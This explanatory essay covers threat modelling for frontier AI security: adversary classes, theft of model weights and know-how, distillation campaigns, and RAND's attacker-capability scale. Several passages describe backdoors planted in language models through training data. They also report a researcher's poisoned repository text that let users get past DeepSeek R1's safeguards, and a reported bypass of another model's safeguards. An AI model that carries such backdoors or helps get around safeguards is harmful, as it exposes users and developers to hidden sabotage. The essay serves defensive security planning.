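# Threat modelling for AI security: great-power rivals, rogue states and non-state groups

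## What a threat model is and who the adversaries are

A threat model for AI security is a written account of who might attack an advanced AI system, what they would want, how they could get at it and what harm would follow. Engineers have drawn up threat models for ordinary software for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability, now draw them up too. Governments also have a stake in these threat models because a stolen AI model could cause harm well beyond the company that lost it.

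The main use of a threat model is to decide where limited money goes. A frontier developer, or a defence ministry with its own AI system, has a fixed security budget, and the cost of protection depends heavily on whether it is preparing for Chinese intelligence, North Korean hackers, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines what a developer would need to protect its research know-how from increasingly capable attackers. It judges that a company can probably manage organised criminals and dishonest staff within its ordinary structure, by classifying its data, dividing up its networks and running a programme to spot insiders. Against the strongest states, a company might need isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, staff vetting to government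 standards, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to, and it might not manage all of this without a government's help. The study does not try to judge which adversary a developer should plan for, and a developer needs a threat model to decide that.

The developer and the ministry may reach different answers from the same facts. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. They concluded that AI companies face threats from states that no company can meet alone, and that some protective measures make no commercial sense for a single firm. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so they stand to gain from this conclusion, but the reasoning behind it is ordinary economics. If a terrorist group steals a developer's model, the developer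 loses trade secrets and some reputation, but other people bear most of the harm, which a ministry has to count in full.

### The four parts

A threat model needs to cover what the defender is protecting, who might attack it, how they could do so, and what would happen if they succeeded. For example, an AI developer might plan for a foreign intelligence service that recruits one of its engineers to steal the weights of its newest model (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), then runs the model for its own ends. The right defence depends on each of these parts, and a better firewall would not stop the recruited engineer.

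Writers in the field use the term more loosely than this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define threat modelling as finding a system's vulnerabilities and anticipating how people could exploit or misuse it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treat it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacker's side and the defender's for a chosen set of data. In the British Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* (2025), officials assess the attackers' motivation, intent and capability at an earlier stage, before specialists map the service, mark the boundaries where one component has to trust another, and work out the paths an attacker could take. A software team working this way can produce a good threat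 model while knowing almost nothing about foreign governments. For a frontier AI model, the cost depends so heavily on who the attacker is that the threat model itself has to include the attacker's identity.

An attacker's possible routes are easiest to analyse as chains of events. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual for federal agencies, describes a threat scenario as an ordered series of events that starts with a particular source and ends in harm. The order matters because attackers can reach some weaknesses only after using others. An unguarded storage server, for example, is a small problem until somebody has a login to the internal network.

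To assess the likelihood of harm, NIST has analysts estimate the chance that somebody starts an attack within a stated period, then the chance that the attack, once under way, does damage. They combine the two estimates and consider the result alongside the size of the harm. Separate estimates help in comparing adversaries, since a gang may attack often and nearly always fail, while a state attacks rarely and succeeds. NIST also cautions that such assessments are often imprecise, because the data and the assessors' judgments are subjective.

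### Capability, intent and opportunity

A threat model needs a test for who counts as an adversary, since almost anyone might in principle want to attack a famous company. *Cyber Intelligence Part 5* (Lee, 2015), a short primer on threat intelligence, breaks a threat into three components. Intent is an actor's desire to target this particular organisation, capability is the means to do it, and opportunity is the opening the actor needs, which may be a flaw in software or hardware, or a person. In Lee's view, an actor with intent and capability but no opportunity is not a threat.

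Suppose a criminal gang wants to steal a developer's newest model and demand a ransom for it. The gang has broken into many companies, so it has both intent and capability. The developer keeps the weights on machines that nobody can reach from outside the building, so the gang has no way in. Then a maintenance contractor with a pass to the building runs up gambling debts, and the gang finds out. Its intent and capability have not changed, but it now has an opportunity and has become a threat.

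Defenders have most control over opportunity, and much everyday security work consists of closing openings. Lee argued that capability is the easiest component to observe, because many attack methods are public and attackers reuse the ones that work. Intent is harder to observe because a defender has to infer it from what attackers have done before and from what the organisation holds that they might want. A company that doesn't understand its own assets will therefore also misjudge its attackers' intent.

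Lee's test works less well against strong attackers. A state with time and money can create an opening by recruiting an employee or paying researchers to look for undiscovered flaws. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the ways adversaries respond to defences, such as waiting, adding resources, changing their method or picking a softer target. Its criteria for adversaries are capability, intent and targeting, and it treats openings separately as vulnerabilities. This distinction matters because the effect of closing an opening depends on the adversary. It will often stop a gang that is working through a long list of companies, because the next company is easier to attack. If an intelligence service has orders to get one particular model, closing the opening delays the attack and makes it more expensive.

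### Model weights, and why nobody can undo their theft

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights, the model's design and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because they combine the computing power, data and engineering improvements that make training expensive. Producing the weights costs an enormous amount and running them costs little by comparison, so a thief avoids nearly the whole cost. RAND also focused on weights because a company has some hope of guarding a very large file that few people ever need to read in full. A model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

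A developer that runs its model only on servers it controls can monitor for misuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's lead author pointed out that theft removes all of these safeguards at once. The thief runs the model elsewhere, without monitoring, and can remove the refusals with a little further training.

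The developer also cannot recall stolen weights or switch them off, as a bank can cancel a stolen card, because the weights run without the developer's involvement. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty in recalling open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hosting site can take the file down, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy can keep running and sharing it. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief is also free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a legitimate company reasons to be careful.

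When Rodriguez objected that a stolen model soon goes out of date, Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on the model's use. In a race between countries, the next generation reduces the stolen model's value, though the thief may still have gained years. If someone wants to do one terrible thing and has a model good enough to help, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

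Open-weight models set a firmer limit on the damage from theft. Stealing a model adds little if a comparable one is free to download, and RAND excluded models with public weights from its study. The damage from a theft is therefore the harm that the stolen model makes possible beyond what public models already allow, and it changes with each new release of an open or closed model.

### Three classes of adversary

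The people who might want such a model fall into three broad classes, which differ in their resources and in the consequences they face if caught.

A great-power rival is a state with leading cyber forces and an advanced AI industry or the ambition to build one. In American analyses this means China and, for cyber operations, Russia. Such a state can use spies, physical break-ins and access to telecommunications networks as well as hackers, and its officers can break foreign law without fear of arrest at home. Its main restraint is the risk of exposure. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI models, identifies states as the most likely attackers but finds that attribution (the judgement of who carried out an attack) constrains them, since a state caught attacking American companies faces diplomatic damage and risks retaliation.

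A non-state actor is a person or group that no government directs, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone hacker. Their skills range from almost none to very high, and their motives include money, ideology and amusement. Usually no government shields them, so an employee who steals or sabotages a model may face prosecution under espionage laws as well as a civil suit. That prospect deters most people, but it is unlikely to deter a terrorist who expects to die. Insiders do not fit neatly into one class, because an employee acting alone is a non-state actor, while one recruited by a foreign intelligence service gives a state a way into the company.

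Analysts commonly class North Korea and Iran as rogue states, separate from great-power rivals and non-state groups. They are governments, so their hackers have salaries, time and protection from arrest that a gang can't count on. But they have far fewer resources than China, and neither has a frontier AI industry, so a stolen model would give them something they could not soon build.

North Korea and Iran probably also have less to lose from exposure than great powers do. Great powers are restrained largely by the risk to their trade, investment and diplomatic standing, and years of sanctions have already stripped North Korea and Iran of much of that. This is an inference from their position. Both governments still have a great deal to lose from military force, and both depend on trade with China, which gives Beijing some leverage over them.

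### The label "rogue state"

"Rogue state" is a political label with no standing in international law, and no court or international body decides which states qualify. American officials made it common in the 1990s for governments they accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction and sponsoring terrorism. The State Department dropped it in 2000 in favour of "states of concern", and the next administration brought it back.

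Critics object that Washington has applied the label "rogue state" according to its own disputes, that the label groups together countries with quite different aims, and that it implies a government too irrational to deter. The last objection matters most for a threat model, because an analyst who takes the label at face value has assumed a government's intent before looking at any evidence.

Analysts keep using "rogue state" mostly because the alternatives are worse at separating countries like North Korea from China. "Nation-state", the usual word in cybersecurity, covers both, and so does "hostile state", the phrase that Britain's National Protective Security Authority sets beside terrorism in *Protective Security Risk Management*. Nevo, in the same interview, named rogue states alongside terrorist organisations and anarchist hackers as actors who would use AI for harm, without defining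 the term. It works as shorthand for a hostile, heavily sanctioned state that has modest resources but still runs cyber operations. When the evidence concerns only one of the two countries, the analyst should name that country instead.

### The order of the work

Under British protective-security guidance, organisations identify their assets, then the threats to them, then the likelihood and impact of each threat, and only then decide on spending, starting with the greatest risks. A threat model for advanced AI can follow the same order but cover the adversary in more detail. It begins with what an attacker could take and what each class of attacker would want it for. It then grades adversaries by ability, usually on RAND's five-step scale, and reviews the public evidence on each class. An analyst can then rank the threats, a step on which policy analysts disagree, combine them in one estimate,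 and choose which adversaries to spend money defending against. Both NIST and the Government Security Group tell organisations to repeat the exercise when models, attackers or defences change.

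## Listing what can be taken and what each adversary would want it for

A frontier developer holds at least five things that an attacker might target. The first is the model's weights. The second is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The third is the model's outputs, the answers and code that customers receive, which a competitor can collect to train its own model in a process called distillation. The fourth is the model's integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly tampered with it. The fifth is ordinary user access, an account that lets its holder use the model.

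An analyst can list these assets against the adversaries in a table. Non-state actors need two columns, because gangs want money and terrorist groups mostly have other aims. The entries below are based on each adversary's aims and resources and do not yet take into account evidence of attacks.

| Asset | Great-power rival | North Korea and Iran | Criminal gangs | Terrorists and lone attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
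| Weights | Strong motive, above all for an unreleased model that speeds up research | Strong motive: an ability they could not soon build | Ransom or resale; selling access to the model would not pay | Misuse without safeguards, or publication on principle |
| Know-how | Strongest motive: it improves every later model | Little use without chips and researchers, but they could sell it | Resale only | Little use, apart from cheap ways to improve a downloaded model |
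| Outputs | Strong motive for its AI companies | Some use in improving small models | Little use | Little use |
| Integrity | Strong motive where a rival's government relies on the model | Some motive, for sabotage | Poor return for the effort | Some motive, but only crude methods |
| User access | Useful, though its own models can often stand in | Strong motive | Strong motive: the cheapest option | Strong motive: the cheapest option |

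### Who has reason to steal the weights

Frontier models run on expensive chips, which suggests that only states have a reason to steal one. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, by Banerjee, a co-author of *AI Integrity*, gives this view some support in what he describes as a hastily written list. He argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. Even if the developer had kept the model private, it could release its best model and undercut the thief. The thief would also learn little about building the next model, because weights reveal a model's design but not much about how its developer trained it.

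On this account, the best target is a model that a developer uses internally but has not released. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could steal it, run it in secret and catch up. Few organisations outside a great power have a research programme big enough to benefit.

Other uses of stolen weights need far less. A gang can demand a ransom by threatening to publish its copy, and an activist who thinks everyone should have the model only has to upload it. A thief could also sell the weights to a state, and Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay more than $100 million. He doubts that the price would hold up, partly because few countries would want the model and partly because open-weight models are close behind the frontier (the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap for one leading Chinese model at four to six months). *AI Integrity* leaves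 criminals out of its list of likely saboteurs partly because they would make more money by stealing weights, which assumes that they could profit from the theft.

Running a stolen model privately also costs less than it might seem. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion learned numbers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte per number, sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips could hold it with room to spare. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Sixteen would cost about $115 an hour, or $2,800 a day, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. Serving thousands of customers would take far more chips. Renting any chips also leaves payment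 records and puts the stolen file on somebody else's machines.

So states are not the only ones with reason to steal weights, but they have by far the best chance of getting the file out of a well-defended company. A state also has more reason than an activist to hide the theft, and publishing the model could reveal it. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and use it to recognise a published copy.

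### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A great power with its own AI industry may want the know-how more than the weights. A stolen model goes out of date, while a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A country short of advanced chips can therefore make up part of the shortage with better methods. One example Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who took that method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each later model much more useful.

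A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe, so a gang would do better to sell it. Know-how about improving a model after its main training run, or about getting more out of it in use, is an exception, because a small team can often afford to apply these methods to a model it has downloaded. A terrorist group could gain more from one of them than from any secret about large-scale training.

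Engineers can keep weights on a few servers and off every laptop, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND study's workshop pointed out that the idea for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

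Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes, or attack vectors, in nine categories that run from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Most of the list comes from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six additions reflect the fact that people can carry or overhear an idea:

- former employees
- outsiders who draw secrets out of staff in conversation
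- someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoned training data that later causes a model to leak secrets

Twenty experts in the study rated how feasible each route would be for five grades of attacker. They judged several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, to be feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people.

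The study then sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each grade of attacker, and each level includes the measures below it. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 formalises this sharing by dividing research into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a planted employee could reach only one. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in a field where researchers often need to combine ideas.

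These levels rest on expert judgement rather than records of attacks against AI companies, and the experts disagreed about the more expensive measures. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

### The 2026 advisory on distillation

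Outputs are hard to guard because the developer sells them. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI developers. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

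The agencies alleged that the companies wanted particular skills, such as step-by-step reasoning, coding, customer service and using software tools to carry out tasks. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies reached the models mostly by commercial routes, either directly or through cloud providers, resellers that offer many models, and grey-market intermediaries that get around limits on customers' locations. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. All this breaks the American companies' terms of use, but none of it requires breaking into a server, so better protection for the weights would not have stopped it.

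At least one detail in the advisory must be wrong. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The list is therefore poor evidence of what went into either DeepSeek model, though the error does not disprove the wider accusation.

The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, as reported in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Beijing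 encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which they would have had less need to do if they were acting on orders.

The six companies fall somewhere between a state and a private group. Their aim is commercial, and the advisory credits them with money, engineers and persistence, but not with spies or tapped phone lines. However, their government probably knows what they are doing and has not stopped them, and an ordinary gang cannot count on that. A developer that listed them only as "China" would prepare for the wrong methods. If it listed them as ordinary competitors, it would expect a lawsuit to deter them, which is probably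 wrong. They deserve a separate entry, with a note that Beijing could change the threat by ordering them to stop or by asking for what they have collected.

On 9 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusation baseless, in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry had given much the same answer to the charge against Moonshot in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according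 to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that is relevant to whether the practice is wrong, not to whether the six companies did it. In its September statement, the ministry addressed the evasion of geographic limits only by complaining that such limits are unfair.

The value of the outputs is also unclear. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The best sign that outputs matter is a report in The Business Times, citing an unnamed source, that Z.AI's next flagship model fell behind schedule partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution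 told VOA that such safeguards mainly affect the refinement of existing models, and that limits on computing have more effect on the large training runs behind new ones.

Large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* points out, so outputs are most useful to a company that already has those chips. Small-scale distillation takes few resources. Reuters described a 2024 project in which Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. A small team in Iran or North Korea could do something similar.

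Criminals and terrorists would mostly rather use a model than copy it. An account is cheap, and stealing the weights would gain them little unless the developer's safeguards blocked what they wanted to do. A way around the safeguards is therefore valuable in itself. The US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The government treated access to the models as something to guard even though nobody had stolen either one.

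### Who would plant a backdoor

An attacker can also change how a model behaves without stealing it. *AI Integrity* separates sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The crudest form of subversion is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. For example, a coding model might introduce security flaws only when working on software for the American government.

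*AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely attackers, mainly because tampering gives the attacker nothing to sell but can greatly benefit a government that wants a rival's weapons, ministries or software to fail. States also have the money and patience for such work, and they have sabotaged other technologies. *AI Integrity* cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. It rates insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, but terrorists as less likely than states to succeed. It suggests that North Korea would also have a strong incentive to tamper if the American government came to rely on AI agents for routine work.

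The one real case in *AI Integrity* was the work of a security researcher, not a state. In 2025 the researcher, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers have also planted backdoors with only 250 malicious documents, though in models far smaller than those at the frontier. One person can therefore poison public data, but cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. A precise backdoor is easier to plant in the private data that developers use in later stages of training, but doing so usually takes an insider. The case for ranking states first is strongest for attacks on this private data.

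Criminals are missing from the ranking because ransomware and theft pay better. This may change, since a backdoor in a popular coding model could give a gang access to thousands of companies, and better AI tools will probably make one easier to plant.

### Protecting the weights and little else

Developers have had the most detailed guidance on protecting weights. RAND published its security levels for weights in 2024 and the equivalent for know-how only in July 2026, and *AI Integrity* found no comparable framework for tampering. A developer that follows the most complete guidance could put its weights on isolated servers and wrongly believe it had dealt with the threat. A competitor could still collect its outputs through thousands of accounts, a departing researcher could take the training recipe to a new job, and a stranger could plant text in the public data used to train its next model.

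A developer can sensibly protect some assets more than others, provided it has considered who would want each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat securing weights as a foundation for securing know-how, partly because weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them. They also accept that a developer might protect its weights to the fourth level and its know-how only to the second, if it judges that attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

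Protecting one asset can also damage another. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to detect suspicious use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to customers they suspect of distilling their models. A company that suspects the wrong customer makes its model less reliable for an honest user, who won't know the answers are worse.

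## Grading what an adversary can do

A criminal gang and an intelligence service may both want a developer's weights, but the intelligence service can try many attacks that the gang cannot, so a threat model needs a way to measure the difference. Other writers on AI security have borrowed a scale from RAND (2024), which sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them.

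### Five levels of operational capacity

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target |
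| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
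| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access that a government has built up over decades |

Each row describes the top of its level. An operation belongs at OC3 if it is too strong for OC2 but no stronger than roughly ten professionals with several months and $1 million. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and many attackers will fall between two of them. Thirty professionals with $3 million would exceed the OC3 limit and count as OC4, even if none of them could tap a phone line.

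Each level includes the abilities of all those below it, so a developer preparing for OC4 has to expect ordinary phishing emails and insiders, who first appear at OC3, as well as spies.

The levels' titles are only examples of who might fit, and the definitions override them. A "cybercrime syndicate" that turns out to be one competent person with $5,000 is an OC2 attacker. The levels apply to operations, not organisations. A capable hacking group works at OC2 when it attacks companies more or less at random, and at OC3 when it spends months on one of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer's threat model therefore has to name the countries that might attack and judge how high a priority its AI model would be for each.

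OC3 is the most mixed of the five categories. It groups a disgruntled senior researcher with ten outside hackers who have more skill and money but no inside access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that claims to be ready for OC3 needs defences against both.

Grading by budget alone can also underrate a state, because the budgets cover a single operation. A state that has already paid for its tools, front companies and listening posts can reuse them at little extra cost, so its $2 million operation may be far stronger than a gang's operation with the same budget.

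Writers who borrow the scale sometimes loosen its definitions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the levels to describe types of criminal and expands OC2 from a single individual to "about 1–3 individuals". The change is small, but three people can divide up the work, so two analyses that both refer to OC2 may describe different attackers.

### Scoring 38 routes to the weights

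To estimate what attackers at each level could do, RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights. The researchers included a route if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. They then scored every route from 1 to 5 at each level. A few of the scores show the pattern:

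| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an undiscovered software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing somebody | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each score from 1 to 5 represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. If a route consists of beating a particular defence, the score assumes that the company has that defence. Where a level includes very different attackers, as OC3 does, the score is for whichever of them is best at that route.

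An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so the scores do not estimate the chance of theft. An operation that needed three steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed only about half the time. A score of 1 also does not mean that a route is impossible. If ten amateurs each had a 10% chance of success, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

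The scores also reflect willingness, because RAND asked experts to consider whether an attacker who needed a particular attack to steal the weights would go ahead with it, given its cost and risk. This is sensible, since few governments would send armed men into an American office building. But an analyst who multiplies such a score by a separate estimate of the attacker's intent will count part of the attacker's reluctance twice.

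The scores come from interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies. The experts gave estimates, commented on a draft set of scores and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published figure is therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than a true average. The researchers also set aside claims that the evidence contradicted, such as the claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. If nobody challenged a score, the experts may all have agreed with it, or they may only have chosen not to comment.

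By RAND's count, eight routes are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

- planting backdoors in security products
- working out the weights from a model's answers
- picking up signals that leak from equipment
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- planting job candidates
- putting pressure on the organisation itself

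A ninth route in the table, a military takeover, fits the same description, but it scores only a 2, and only at OC5. Most of the other eight involve people, buildings or hardware, so a developer that moves from planning for criminals to planning for a state needs more than a bigger cybersecurity team.

The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the numbers in the last two columns of the table are much less certain than those in the first three. They disagreed much more about human intelligence, physical access and suppliers, which matter most in defending against a state, than about conventional hacking. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, and many of the national-security experts said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its scores could well be too low. They could also be too high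 for a company with much better security than the average one the experts had in mind.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels when they studied the theft of know-how, but changed the scoring. Their experts rated each route on a binary scale, and the researchers converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A 4 therefore mostly reflects how many experts thought a route feasible, while a 4 in the earlier study stands for a 60% to 80% chance of success. Analysts should not compare the two sets of scores directly.

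### Older scales

Governments and security companies were grading attackers long before AI model weights became a security concern. In 2013 a Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, which sorts adversaries into six tiers and matches strategies to them. Well-run defences can hold off Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, defenders need to prepare to limit the damage as well as fix known weaknesses. The task force thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the United States would also have to deter them.

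This approach relies on the strongest attackers being states with a lot to lose. The Defense Science Board accepted that terrorists and lone attackers would not be deterred, but it placed them in the low and middle tiers, where defence is more likely to work. Neither deterrence nor defence would suit a strong attacker with little to lose. The task force also noted that small Pentagon test teams, working for a short time, had disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers had to more or less start again. The skill an attacker needs depends heavily on how good the target's defences are, so a feasibility score means little unless it specifies the target.

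Other scales combine ability with identity. The research organisation MITRE's Cyber Prep method lists typical actors and goals for each threat level. Its top level includes a nation-state's military and a "very sophisticated and capable insurgent or terrorist group". The OC scale places well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3, two levels below the top.

In 2012 NIST replaced its *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) with a guide that uses the three criteria for adversaries described in the first section. Analysts grade each criterion separately, from very low to very high. This keeps ability separate from willingness, although the capability grade still combines skill and resources. The guide also contains long tables of things an adversary might do. A note in *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an internal outline by the internet-address body ICANN,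 calls one of these tables a "giant list" that needs radical thinning.

*STIX v2.1*, a language from the international standards body OASIS that organisations use to share information about cyber threats, goes further in separating the parts of an attacker's ability. *Threat Actor Sophistication* grades skill in seven steps from "none" to "strategic", the level for attackers who can influence supply chains to introduce weaknesses. *Attack Resource Level*, adapted from a 2007 Intel publication, grades resources in six steps from "individual" to "government". The drafters kept the two lists separate because a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources, while a near-beginner may have those of an organised crime ring.

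In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Threat Actor Sophistication Levels*, one participant wanted to adopt an existing scale, such as the Pentagon task force's or Intel's, and warned that combining several would only cause confusion where they overlapped. Several overlapping scales are still in use, so an analyst who reads that an attacker is at "level 5" has to find out which scale is meant.

### Why records of past attacks are not enough

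The two best-known frameworks in cybersecurity describe attacks and do not grade attackers. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and a defender tries to interrupt the sequence. ATT&CK, which MITRE maintains, is a catalogue of tactics from real incidents. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) objects that both frameworks describe what attackers have done but include little about who the attackers were or what resources they had.

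This matters more to a frontier developer than to a bank, which can learn from decades of attacks on banks. Some of the people a developer worries about have never attacked an AI company, and some will become dangerous only once they have the model. The records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they probably make attackers look less skilled than they are. ATT&CK is still very useful once an analyst has chosen an adversary, because testers can imitate the behaviour it lists. RAND drew on ATT&CK but replaced its structure with a shorter list that focused on stealing weights and that readers outside cybersecurity could follow.

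### How developers describe attackers

Frontier developers already have to imagine future attackers when they write safety policies, which promise safeguards if a model reaches certain abilities. Zhang collected the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of anyone who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

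Some descriptions are specific. The coding-model company Magic describes a computer science student with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Amazon explains that a "moderately skilled actor" might have an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks. Others use a category, such as "terrorists" or "professional hackers" in OpenAI's policy, or an adjective, such as Microsoft's "low-skilled". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot take a model back once they release it.

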